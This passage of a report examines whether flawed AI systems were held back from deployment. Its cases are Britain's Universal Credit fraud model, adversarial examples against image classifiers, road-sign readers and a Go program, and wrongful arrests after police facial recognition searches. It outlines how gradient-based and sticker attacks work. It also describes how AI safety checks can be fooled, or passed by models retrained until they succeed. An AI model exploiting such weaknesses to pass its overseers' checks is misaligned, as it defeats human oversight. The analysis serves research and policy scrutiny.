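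The first one with numbers was DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), which covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. The model referred non-UK nationals to an employee 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, and the referrals were about equally likely to be right in both groups. It referred people aged 55 to 65 2.8 times as often as people aged 35 to 44, though their referrals were only 0.58 times as likely to be right. (A referral counts as right if the employee refused the advance.)

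By the standard Amsterdam chose, the British result is worse than that of the model Amsterdam decided not to use. If referrals are equally reliable in both groups but people in one group are referred 2.27 times as often, they are also wrongly referred about 2.27 times as often. The comparable figure for non-Dutch applicants in Amsterdam's first tests was about 1.3. For people aged 55 to 65, the British ratio must be above 2.8, because a larger share of their referrals was also wrong.

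DWP considered a higher referral rate for a group acceptable if those referrals were correspondingly more likely to be right. It also argued that fraudsters who lie about their circumstances can make an honest group look risky. DWP acknowledged that the results for older claimants and foreign nationals were inconsistent even by its own test. It decided to retrain the model and keep it running.

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, also used data matching. In 2025 it suspended child benefit payments to families because faulty travel data suggested that they had left the country. Parents who had not left had to sort out the mistake without the money, a burden similar to the one Robodebt had placed on welfare recipients. The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act, passed the same year, widened checks on claimants' bank accounts.

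### Human review and the money saved

Dutch and British officials defended their models in much the same way, saying that software only picks cases and a person decides. This defense is stronger in Britain than it was in Michigan, where employees had to follow the rules that caused the errors. DWP mixes the model's referrals with randomly selected ones and doesn't tell staff which are which, so they can't just defer to a high score. A wrongly referred claimant typically waits one extra day for an advance. Many honest claimants are probably better off than they were when the department required everyone to attend an appointment before getting one.

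But a reviewer can correct only the decision on the advance, not the extra scrutiny or the wait, which fall more heavily on some groups. People also make wrong decisions without software. DWP cancelled almost 200 fraud penalties issued between 2023 and 2025 because of procedural errors and insufficient evidence, according to Civil Service World's *DWP gives back thousands of pounds in wrongly-collected fraud penalties* (2026). Nothing links those penalties to the model, but they show that human review is a weak safeguard when the reviewers are careless.

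The financial case is weaker than the department first suggested. In July 2025 it said that the model was around three times as effective as random selection and had "contributed to more than halving" the estimated scale of the fraud. In a December letter to the Public Accounts Committee, DWP put the direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 rejected requests. That is at most about £700 per rejection, and under £1.7 million a year from a program that paid out £800 million in 2024–25.

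The department added that its controls as a whole had prevented much more fraud indirectly. They may have, but the evidence is loose because the department's estimates overlap. It put fraud and error in advances at £20–85 million in 2021–22 and £0–60 million in 2024–25, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). "Three times as effective" also doesn't mean that most referrals are right. If fraud and error were at the top of the latest range, they would make up 7.5% of the money advanced. Tripling that gives about 22%, so as a rough guide, more than three in four referrals would still be wrong.

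### Who could see the results, and who could stop the model

| | Amsterdam | Rotterdam | Britain (advances) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Bias and accuracy, before any live use | Accuracy only; bias script never used | Repeated fairness tests on a model in live use |
| Who saw the results | Council, advisers and reporters | City staff, then auditors in 2021 | DWP; the public from late 2024, in part |
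| Who could stop it | An alderman answerable to the council | City officials, under pressure from auditors | DWP |
| Outcome | *Delayed* | *Ignored*, then *withdrawn after harm* | *Restricted* by human review; bias *ignored* until at least July 2025 |

DWP tested its model more often than Rotterdam did, but it alone decided whether the results were good enough, and outsiders had little information to judge them by. In December 2025 the department published a transparency record, also titled *Universal Credit Advances Model*, but withheld how widely the model was used, how it was designed and nearly everything about its training data. It went to court to keep some details secret, according to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*. Some secrecy may be reasonable, since fraudsters could use the details to avoid detection, but it's less clear how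 the error rate for 60-year-olds would help them.

One outside body, the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of European citizens in Britain after Brexit, did visit the department and see classified data. It closed its inquiry in August 2026, satisfied that the model did not use nationality as a risk factor (IMA, *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit*, 2026). This is weak reassurance, because Amsterdam's model didn't use nationality either, and its first version still wrongly flagged people with non-Western nationalities at almost twice the rate of others.

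In October 2026 a member of parliament asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of those referrals had proved right, and how the rates differed between groups. The minister replied that the department does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation," according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). The minister provided none of the requested figures but gave a target of £14.6 billion in savings from work on fraud, error and debt by 2030–31.

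*DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reported that in November the department was testing a new use for AI, choosing which Universal Credit claims to review. The department again promised that staff would make every decision. These reviews cover people already living on the benefit, and can lead the department to decide it has overpaid them. A wrong flag could therefore harm a claimant much more than a day's wait would.

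## Adversarial examples: a flaw unsolved since 2013

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and his colleagues reported that changes to a picture too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, mistake it for something else. The altered pictures became known as adversarial examples. Unlike the averaging behind Robodebt, which was one agency's mistake, this flaw affects nearly every kind of machine learning. Researchers have published defenses against it for more than a decade, and none has fully worked. Over the same years, companies and governments put many machine-learning systems into use. If an unsolved flaw by itself tends to hold systems back, we would expect some of these to have waited for a fix.

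### How the attack works

A digital picture is a list of numbers that give the brightness of each dot, or pixel. An attacker looks for a change, *δ*, that makes the classifier as wrong as possible without altering any pixel by more than a set limit, *ε*. In the most common test, the limit is 8 steps on a brightness scale of 255, or about 3%.

An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate how much its error would change if each pixel were slightly brighter or darker. These rates of change are called gradients. The attacker nudges every pixel in the direction that increases the error, recalculates and repeats. Each nudge has little effect, but together they can change the model's answer. An attacker without a copy can build a similar model, attack that one, and hope that the same picture also fools the real one.

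The standard defense is adversarial training, in which the developer runs this attack on the model while it is learning and teaches it the right answers. The developer looks for the model settings *θ* that achieve

min over *θ* of the average of [ max over |*δ*| ≤ *ε* of the error on *x* + *δ* ],

where *x* is an original picture. The attacker tries to make the error as large as possible, and the developer tries to make that worst case as small as possible. This is expensive. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, put the cost of one such training step at about nine times that of an ordinary step.

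### Why defenses keep failing

A defender has to stop every method of attack, including those nobody has invented yet, because an attacker needs only one that works. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) tested nine defenses that a leading conference had just accepted, and got around seven of them. Some defenses had only made the gradients hard to calculate, which caused the usual attacks to fail in testing but left the weak spots open to anyone who found another way to reach them.

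In his 2022 talk *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, the Google researcher Carlini said that defenses against adversarial examples had made little progress since 2013. Image generators, by comparison, had improved enormously since 2014, and cryptographers had needed less than six years to produce a cipher that he called basically perfect. In his own field, he said, "we can't stop publishing defenses that are broken by undergrads." But he thought researchers had become much better at testing defenses.

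Defenses also tend to make a model less accurate on unaltered pictures. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, explain that ordinary models get some of their accuracy from weak correlations that usually point to the right answer but that an attacker can exploit. A robust model, one that resists such attacks, ignores those correlations and so gets more unaltered pictures wrong.

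*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, compares the accuracy of ordinary and defended image classifiers as of 2022. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the best ordinary model labeled 91% of unaltered pictures correctly. DiffPure, a leading defended system, labeled only 74% of them correctly. It also mislabeled most attacked pictures, getting 43% right, even though the attacker could change each pixel by only half the usual limit.

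The best recent figures come from CIFAR-10, an easier collection of very small pictures in ten categories. Ordinary models get almost all of these right. Bartoldson and colleagues' best model got 74% right under attack, three points above the previous record. It still ranked first on RobustBench, the field's main public ranking, when *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) appeared two years later. *VanillaBench* (2026) took 98 robust CIFAR-10 models from the same ranking, none of them published after 2024. Either progress has stalled or researchers have moved on to other problems.

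The gap is a little smaller than it looks. After showing attacked pictures to people, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that people would get only about 90% right, because the attack sometimes changes a picture so much that the original label no longer fits. They estimated that closing the remaining gap of 16 points with current methods would take about 10³⁰ computing operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips then available.

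### Stickers on road signs

Changing pixels in a computer file is much easier than changing what a moving camera sees. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign in a pattern that looked like graffiti. Their classifier misread the sign as they intended in every laboratory picture and in 84.8% of the video frames filmed from a moving car. In the paper's main example, it read a stop sign as a 45 mph speed limit sign.

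The study, presented at a conference in 2018, became one of the best-known demonstrations of the flaw. But the researchers had built the classifiers themselves and knew exactly how they worked. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first successful physical attack on a commercial system.

Despite this flaw, at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States offered a camera that read road signs by 2023, according to *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024), a study presented in February 2025. The researchers borrowed or rented four recent models. On the roof of a parking garage, they drove the cars at 5 mph past signs with stickers made using three published attacks, each in two versions. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read 25 mph signs, which gave 30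 combinations of car, sign and attack version.

Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed every time, and the other two hid a stop sign from the same car in all three attempts. The overall success rate was 6.7%, while the original papers had reported an average of 52% against unfamiliar models.

The researchers think the way the cars store detections is part of the explanation. In three of the four cars, once the software had detected a sign, it kept the result until the car had passed that spot, even if someone hid the sign for a minute. An attacker who wants to hide a sign must therefore prevent every detection. If the software has ten independent chances to detect the sign and the attack has a 90% chance of working each time, the sign stays hidden throughout only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. But the same design helps an attacker who puts up a fake sign, because one mistaken detection is enough. Over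 ten independent chances, an attack with only a 10% chance of working each time would succeed 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% of the time.

Storing detections can't be the whole explanation. The one car that didn't store them resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign reader, while the vulnerable car did store them. The researchers told its maker about the problem and agreed not to identify the model. There is also no sign that carmakers chose the design as a defense, since it makes sense for a dashboard display too. The tests are reassuring about these attacks, but they covered only sunny afternoons, low speeds and three runs per combination.

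### A superhuman Go program

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) found the flaw in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. The researchers trained a program that won more than 97% of games against a version of KataGo that played better than any human. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Many AI safety researchers had assumed that the flaw would fade as AI systems became more capable, and Go was a good test of this because Go programs are built to withstand an opponent.

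Even amateurs could beat the attacking program at Go. It won by leading KataGo into a blunder that lost a large group of stones arranged in a loop. Human experts learned to use the same trick without a computer's help. Letting KataGo examine more positions helped only partly. At 10 million positions per move, far more than it needed to outplay any human, it still lost 72% of games.

KataGo's developers began adding such positions to its training in December 2022. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new attack, using a different trick, still beat the strongest version from the end of 2023 in 91% of games. The attack worked less well when KataGo searched more deeply, so the training may have made the program somewhat harder to beat. But the training removed one weakness and left others, much as defenses for image classifiers have done.

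### Did any deployment wait?

Companies used machine learning without waiting for a fix, and many had barely considered the problem. The Microsoft study *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) drew on interviews with 28 organizations, most in sensitive fields such as finance, health care and government. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 did not secure their machine-learning systems against attack. Only six were ready to assign staff to the problem.

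The interviewers asked organizations which attack would hurt them most. Ten chose poisoning, in which someone tampers with the data a model learns from, and two chose adversarial examples. None chose doctored physical objects, perhaps because none made cars or drones. One security analyst said the subject "looks futuristic." Although nobody had solved the problem, many analysts assumed that software toolkits from companies such as Google and Facebook were already secure against such attacks, and some organizations expected their AI suppliers to deal with it.

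A larger survey, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), found that such attacks happened, but rarely. Of 139 people who worked with machine learning, about 17% had seen someone get around an AI system, but only five described an attack aimed at the machine learning itself. Three of the five described altered inputs. Two of those cases involved self-driving vehicles that misread images, and the people who reported them doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. People who dismissed the threat mostly said that an attacker couldn't reach their data, that the attack didn't apply to their product, or that nobody would bother.

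In the same survey, organizations that had suffered an attack, or expected one, had more protections. A survey can't show which came first, but the pattern is consistent with firms responding more to attacks than to published research. Kakkad, Chung and colleagues surveyed only 12 professionals for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), too few to show whether attitudes have changed since.

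### The case for ignoring it

Firms had good reason for their lack of interest, because criminals didn't seem to be using these attacks. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that attackers use simple tactics, so security staff have given defenses a low priority. In a 2023 presentation of the work, Apruzzese and colleagues said they had searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples.

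They also looked at a security company's detector for phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 pages. Most of these looked unlike anything in its training data. In a sample of the rest, the researchers found tricks that criminals had used for decades, and criminals have no reason to learn more mathematical attacks while the old tricks work.

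There are a few exceptions. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) reviews cases from a public catalog that includes both real attacks and tests by security researchers. In one case, people used leaked information to build a copy of a detector made by the security company Proofpoint, then designed inputs to get past the original.

Raff and colleagues turn the argument into a calculation. Suppose that an ordinary model is right in a share *A* of cases, that a share *p* of its inputs are attacks, and that making it robust would reduce its accuracy by *z*. If every mistake costs the same, the robust model is worth having only when

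*z* < *p* × *A*.

If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks, the robust one must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth using. On the ImageNet figures from 2022, where the defense lowered accuracy by 17 points from 91%, about 19% of all inputs would have to be attacks to justify the defense, a share few firms can expect. The real threshold is higher still, because the formula ignores training costs and assumes that a robust model does as well on attacked inputs as on ordinary ones.

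The result depends heavily on the assumption that all mistakes do equal harm. Raff and colleagues give the example of a lender that approves a loan it should have refused. An honest borrower may still repay it, but a fraudster may move the money beyond reach. If a mistake caused by an attacker does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, one attack in 10,000 inputs justifies about the same loss of accuracy as one in 100 does when all mistakes are equally harmful.

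They recommend that most firms use cheaper protections, such as restricting who can use the model, adding human-written rules, retraining the model regularly and checking a random sample of its decisions. They make an exception for models that attackers have stolen or can take apart because customers own copies. Their example is the antivirus program Cylance. People found text in the product that it treated as evidence of safe software, and when they added that text to malicious files, the program accepted the files. The company's response reportedly included making the model more robust. By the same reasoning, carmakers should take the problem more seriously than most firms, because anyone can buy a car and study the system that reads road signs.

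*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still argues that most defenses against such attacks bring little benefit to programs that detect network intruders, because there is no concrete evidence that real intruders use gradients. But it relies on earlier work by Apruzzese and others for the claim that such evidence is lacking.

Ignoring the flaw was therefore probably reasonable for most of these firms, provided that attacks stayed rare and did limited damage. But attackers attack more often when they can gain more. Fake fingers, for example, were mainly a demonstration for specialists until Indians could withdraw cash with a fingerprint. Criminals have a similar reason to change tactics when a model protects more money or replaces an older check they had learned to beat. Attacks can also become easier, as happened with prompt injection, where an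 attacker only needs to write a sentence.

A second weakness in the argument is that a survey can't distinguish rare attacks from unnoticed ones. A successful adversarial example looks like an ordinary mistake, as the two reports about self-driving vehicles show. Apruzzese and colleagues themselves say they can't yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients.

The label for this case is *ignored*. Nobody seems to have documented a company postponing a launch until its model could withstand adversarial examples, though some quiet cancellations may have gone unrecorded. Some products had protections around the model. Facebook's spam filter, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe it, has several layers that each mix machine learning with other techniques, and an attacker has to get past all of them. But those layers are there mainly to stop spam, so it is hard to count them as a restriction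 caused by this flaw. The flaw didn't slow deployment, but many of the systems were not high-stakes and the known harm is small, so the case doesn't show that deployers were reckless.

### Odds of a solution, and what a failed check would do

FAR.AI's 2023 essay asks whether anyone will solve the problem before *transformative AI*, meaning AI powerful enough to change the economy and society profoundly. It counts the problem as solved when attackers can't in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. This is a low bar. A system could still meet it if people could permanently trick it into giving them 10% more in a trade. The essay gives these odds, which are the researchers' personal estimates:

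| When someone solves the problem | Probability |
|---|---|
| Before transformative AI | 20% |
| After transformative AI | 45% |
| Never | 35% |

The first figure reflects the chance of a sudden insight or of steady progress as models improve. The second is higher because much of the economy would then depend on vulnerable systems, which would attract far more money to the problem, and because AI could do part of the research. The main argument for "never" is that better AI helps attackers as well as defenders. Intelligence doesn't guarantee that humans are safe from manipulation either, and some people have lost their savings to cults. The lack of a new CIFAR-10 record since 2024 is slight evidence against the first outcome, though results on small images are a poor guide to catastrophic failures.

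The 45% estimate is based on the assumption that people will pay for a solution once vulnerable systems are already earning money. In that case, the systems would be in use before the flaw was fixed, which is the opposite of what we would expect from the natural brake.

When a laboratory uses one AI system to check another for dangerous behavior, the checking system is itself a machine-learning model, so it can be fooled. FAR.AI also expects that a laboratory whose expensive new model fails the check will be reluctant to abandon it and will probably "tweak its training process, and try again." Each new attempt gives a dangerous model another chance to pass. If a check catches a dangerous model nine times out of ten and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of five dangerous versions passes is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%.

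Repeated attempts can also be legitimate, since engineers fix models by adjusting and retesting them. But the adjustments may teach the model to pass the check without removing the problem, as happened with the defenses that only hid their gradients. A laboratory could guard against this by keeping a separate check that it never used to guide training. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions was even less cautious with its fraud model, which it kept in use while planning to retrain it.

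## Police facial recognition, 2011 to 2026

After the airport and street trials of 2001 to 2003, police interest shifted from finding wanted people in crowds to identifying unknown people in photographs. Britain opened its Police National Database in 2011 and added face searches in 2013. American police searched mugshots and often driver's license photos. *The Perpetual Line-Up* (Garvie, Bedoya and Frankle, 2016), a report from Georgetown University's law school, estimated that half of American adults had photos in a collection that police could search by face.

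Adversarial examples caused little harm that we know of, because hardly anyone used them. Face searches go wrong even without an attacker, and a wrong result can put an innocent person in jail. Researchers had also shown by 2012 that face recognition software was less accurate for some groups of people than for others.

### How a search works

An officer starts with a picture of an unknown suspect, usually from a security camera. The software compares the face with every face the police have on file, gives each comparison a similarity score, and shows the operator the highest-scoring faces in order. If nobody sets a minimum score, every search returns a full list, even when the suspect isn't on file and the top result is only the closest lookalike.

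The minimum score is called the match threshold. As in Tampa, a higher threshold means fewer false matches but more missed suspects, especially with poor pictures. A larger collection needs a higher threshold. The British database holds about 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on its search software. If one stranger in a million resembles a suspect closely enough to pass the threshold, a search of the database will return about 19 strangers. If only one in 100 million does, roughly one search in six will still return a stranger.

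In 2018 the ACLU tested Rekognition, a facial recognition program sold by Amazon, by comparing the 535 members of Congress with 25,000 mugshots. At its default threshold of 80%, the program matched 28 members to somebody else's mugshot. That is about one false match in 480,000 comparisons, yet it affected 5% of Congress. Amazon replied that police should set the threshold at 95%, and later said 99%, but the product did not require either. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, then Amazon's best-known police customer, told Gizmodo in 2019 that it used no threshold at all.

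### Who gets the wrong matches

*Face Recognition Performance* (Klare, Burge and colleagues, 2012), co-written by someone who worked for the FBI, gave the early warning that accuracy varied between groups of people. It tested six programs, three of them commercial, on mugshots from a Florida sheriff's office. The commercial programs were all less accurate for women, Black people and people aged 18 to 30. According to the Georgetown researchers, they did 5% to 10% worse on Black faces than on white ones. One of the commercial programs came from Cognitec, a German company that supplied several American police forces. Its software also searches the British database.

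A police chief could easily have missed an article in an engineering journal, but the suppliers had less excuse. In 2016, engineers at two leading suppliers told the Georgetown researchers that they did not test for racial bias.

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), a much more widely known study, used 1,270 photographs of members of parliament to test three commercial programs that guess whether a face is male or female. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Guessing someone's sex is a different task from finding them in a database, so police suppliers could correctly say that the study hadn't tested their products.

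In December 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published tests of 189 programs from 99 developers on about 18 million photographs. In one-to-one comparisons, many programs falsely matched Black and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. In searches of American mugshots, Black women had the highest rate of false matches. But some of the most accurate programs showed no detectable gap between groups when searching a database. From then on, a police force worried about bias could buy a better program instead of waiting for a scientific advance.

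The best programs have since become extremely accurate on good photographs. By 2025 the Japanese company NEC had reached an error rate of 0.07% in the institute's search test on 12 million people. The institute publishes error rates by sex, age and region of birth, and many of the products it tests still have large gaps between groups. Police pictures are also often much worse than those in the main tests.

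### Bans, pauses and reversals

San Francisco banned its police from using facial recognition in May 2019, the first large American city to do so. Boston and Portland, Oregon, followed in 2020. That June, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, IBM left the facial recognition business. Amazon suspended police use of its Rekognition software for a year and later extended the pause indefinitely. Microsoft said it wouldn't sell the technology to American police departments until a federal law regulated it.

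These cases count as *delayed*, but they are weak evidence for the natural brake because campaigners and protesters had demanded the delays. The company pauses also had less effect than the publicity suggested, because none of the three companies was a leading police supplier. Detroit's police bought their software from DataWorks Plus, and many other forces used Clearview AI, which had copied billions of photographs from the internet. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco's police had got around the city's ban by asking other agencies to run at least five searches for them, although none of the searches identified anyone.

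Some bans did not last long. New Orleans introduced one in December 2020 and relaxed it in July 2022 to allow searches for suspects in violent crimes. Virginia banned most local police use in 2021 and lifted the ban a year later, on condition that the software find at least 98% of the people it should in tests by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, with little variation between demographic groups. This rule bars software that fails the tests, but the 98% threshold doesn't measure how often a program picks the wrong person, which is the main risk to innocent people.

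In 2019, Axon, the largest American maker of police body cameras, took its ethics board's advice and kept face matching off its cameras. In December 2025, it began testing the feature with the police in Edmonton, Canada.

### The case for searching anyway

Police kept the technology mainly because, when they had a picture of a suspect but no name, it gave them a list of candidates they would otherwise not have had. New York's police department handled 9,850 requests for face searches in 2019 and found 2,510 possible matches, including in 68 murders and 66 rapes. Those matches were not convictions, and detectives might have solved some of the cases anyway.

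The older ways of identifying suspects are also unreliable. Mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to about 69% of the American convictions that DNA evidence had overturned by 2020, according to the Innocence Project, a group that works to free wrongly convicted people. A program that suggests the right person more often than eyewitnesses do could reduce the number of innocent people in prison, even if it makes some mistakes.

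Police forces also say that the software doesn't decide anything. Under most American policies, a match is only an investigative lead, so a detective must find other evidence before arresting anyone. If detectives follow the rule, a false match wastes an afternoon of their time, and the innocent person may never hear of it. Unequal error rates would still lead police to investigate the wrong people more often in some communities than in others, but nobody would go to jail because of these errors.

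### Whether "only a lead" worked

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams outside his home in January 2020, in front of his family, on suspicion of stealing from a boutique. Jones (2026) recounts in *The Face of Criminality* that police held him overnight before showing him two images from the shop's cameras. "No, this is not me," he said. Police had wrongly arrested at least two other men after face searches in 2019, but Williams's case was the first the public heard about. That June the city's police chief, James Craig, said that the software, used alone, would fail to solve a case 95% to 97% of the time. He still wanted to keep it because he expected detectives to do the rest of the investigating.

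Detroit adopted a policy in 2019 of treating face recognition matches only as investigative leads. In February 2023 its police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had nothing to do with. Police had found her as a possible match through a face search, and the victim had then picked her photograph out of a lineup. Woodruff sued the detective, and the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024) supported her.

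The lineup depended on the face search, so it was not the independent evidence that the policy required. A face search scans a huge number of photographs for people who look like the suspect. If police put one of those people in a lineup with five others who match only a rough description, an honest witness will tend to choose the lookalike. The witness's choice then mostly repeats the search result, but the detective counts it as separate evidence.

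*Arrested by AI*, a Washington Post investigation by MacMillan, Ovalle and Schaffer published in January 2025, found 23 police departments with records detailed enough to check. Fifteen of them, in 12 states, had arrested people identified by facial recognition without independent evidence linking them to the crime, in most cases against the department's own policy. The rule that a match is only a lead therefore often failed in the departments that could be checked, but these were not a random sample, so the proportion may not hold for American police departments generally.

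Nobody knows how often detectives followed the rule and discarded a false match. New York's police long said they knew of no wrongful arrest caused by a match, though they ran thousands of searches a year. In April 2025, after a false match, they arrested Trevis Williams, who was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described, and held him for more than two days.

Detroit adopted a stricter rule in June 2024 to settle Robert Williams's lawsuit. The city agreed to stop arresting people based only on a match, or on a match followed only by a lineup. It also agreed to pay Williams $300,000 and to review its cases back to 2017. Detroit police never stopped using the software. Their use counts as *restricted* on paper from 2019, *ignored* in practice for at least some arrests until 2023, and properly *restricted* since the settlement.

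The ACLU counts Kimberlee Williams as the fourteenth person in the United States known to have been wrongly arrested after police relied on a false facial recognition match. Yu and Wessler's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* reports that she lived in Oklahoma and that the warrant came from Maryland, a state she had never visited. Fourteen is small compared with the number of searches, but it is a minimum because police often don't tell suspects that they used the software. Someone who pleads guilty or whose charges are dropped may never find out.

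### Fargo and Jacksonville

Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old woman from Tennessee, spent about six months in custody after a face search linked her to bank thefts in North Dakota. The following details come from her lawsuit, as described in ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026). A woman had used a fake identity card at several banks in the Fargo area. An investigator in neighboring West Fargo ran the card's photo through facial recognition software, which suggested one of Lipps's social media photos as a possible match. Lucas Heck, a Fargo detective, then asked for a warrant.

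Lipps had never been to North Dakota, and she differed from the woman on the banks' cameras in build, facial features and tattoos. Police arrested her in July 2025. Prosecutors dropped the charges after she and her lawyer produced bank records showing she had been in Tennessee, and she left jail on Christmas Eve. By then she had lost her home and her car. She spent part of her time in custody in Tennessee resolving alleged probation violations from an unrelated case, so the match wasn't the only reason she was held for so long. She then stayed in jail in North Dakota because she couldn't pay a $100,000 bond. She sued the city and Heck for $10 million in September 2026 (Ratanpal, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*).

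Better software might not have helped Lipps. A fake identity card can show someone other than the person using it, so even a correct match to the card could lead police to the wrong woman. Somebody needed to compare Lipps with the thief on the video.

Jacksonville, Florida, had several such arrests. A North Carolina man spent more than 50 days in jail over a Jacksonville crime he did not commit, according to Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case* (2026). A sting operation against child sex offenders led to the arrest of another man, whom reporters call Nick. He lost his freedom, $45,000 and, for a time, contact with his daughter, according to Payne's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026). Webster-Bass reported in *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn’t on list of unreliable cops* (2026)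 that the deputy responsible was not on the list of officers considered unreliable.

The case with the fullest account is that of Robert Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers. In November 2023 a man tried to persuade a young girl to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach with him. Dillon was 52 when he sued in 2026 and had never set foot in the city, according to his *First Amended Complaint* (2026). Torpey (2026), in *A 93% AI Facial Recognition Match Helped Get Him Arrested*, describes a further version that his lawyers filed on November 30, 2026, after they had obtained police records. These are one side's allegations, and the city opposes adding them to the case:

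1. A police sergeant photographed a screen that was playing the restaurant's video. The face in his picture was small, partly in shadow and turned to one side. A detective in another city offered to help if he could get a better image, but never received one.
2. On December 15, 2023, an officer at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a search and emailed the result as a match, with the words "Similarity: 93%." He didn't mention that it was only a lead.
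3. Three days later an analyst in the same office put the picture through several face recognition programs and found nothing. Nobody compared the two results or told the detective in Jacksonville Beach, Scott O'Connell.
4. The police put Dillon in a photo lineup with five men aged about 44 to 54, although the girl had described a man in his sixties. They showed it only to the restaurant's manager, who had not seen the incident.
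5. O'Connell asked for records from license plate cameras, which showed no trace of Dillon's truck or motorcycle in the area. He left this out of his request for a warrant.

Dillon had told O'Connell on the phone that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. A deputy arrested Dillon in August 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges two months later. The department promoted O'Connell about a month after that. Police in Jacksonville Beach say they send every warrant request to state prosecutors, who decide whether to proceed.

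The 93% figure probably contributed to the harm because it looks like a probability. A similarity score only measures how alike two pictures are on the program's own scale. In a large enough collection, several people might score 93%, and at most one of them can be the suspect.

In both cases, one agency ran the search and a detective from another sought the warrant. A state police unit had also run the search that led to Robert Williams. The people who know how weak a match is may pass on only a name and a score, and the detective who receives them may assume that somebody has already checked the match. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes police making the same mistake by treating candidates from a search as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest.

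American police use as a whole is classed as *restricted* on paper, because most departments with a policy call a match only a lead, and as *ignored* wherever officers arrested people on a match anyway. The lead-only rule failed mainly because nobody outside the investigation enforced it. A judge who signs a warrant sees what the detective chooses to include, and the suspect, who has the strongest reason to object, learns of the warrant when police come to arrest them.

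### Judges begin to look at matches

A ruling in Kentucky may change what detectives have to tell judges. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of trying to cash a fraudulent check. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, after he showed he had not been at the bank. He sued the detective, Ryan Kilmer, saying Kilmer relied on a face match alone although department policy allowed it only as a lead. Kilmer denies wrongdoing.

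Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the wrongful-arrest suit on November 6, 2026, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report. He wrote that the Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI." He also saw good reason to believe that no judge would have issued the warrant if Kilmer had explained how he came to suspect Osorio.

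At this stage, Meredith also denied Kilmer qualified immunity, which protects American officials from having to pay damages unless they broke a rule that was already clearly established. If other courts agree with Meredith, a detective who relies on a match alone will risk being sued successfully, and police departments will have more reason to enforce their own policies. But other judges don't have to follow a trial court's ruling, and Osorio has so far won only the right to continue his case.

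An Ohio court had been more lenient a year earlier. Cleveland police used a match from Clearview's software to identify Qeyeon Tolbert as a murder suspect, then obtained a warrant to search an apartment linked to him. A state appeals court found that this did not violate his right to a truthful warrant application, according to *Why Facial Recognition Technology Demands A Warrant*. Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition* reports that prosecutors argued the match was only one part of a larger investigation. The two decisions are compatible if the Cleveland detectives had other evidence. It is harder to say how much other evidence is enough and whether a lineup counts, and these questions will probably come up again.

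### Britain raises its threshold and lowers it again

In 2024, British police changed their facial recognition threshold and kept everything else the same, which provided an unusually clean test of whether unreliable AI gets kept out of high-stakes uses. They knew about a flaw, could reduce it without new technology, and measured what they lost by doing so.

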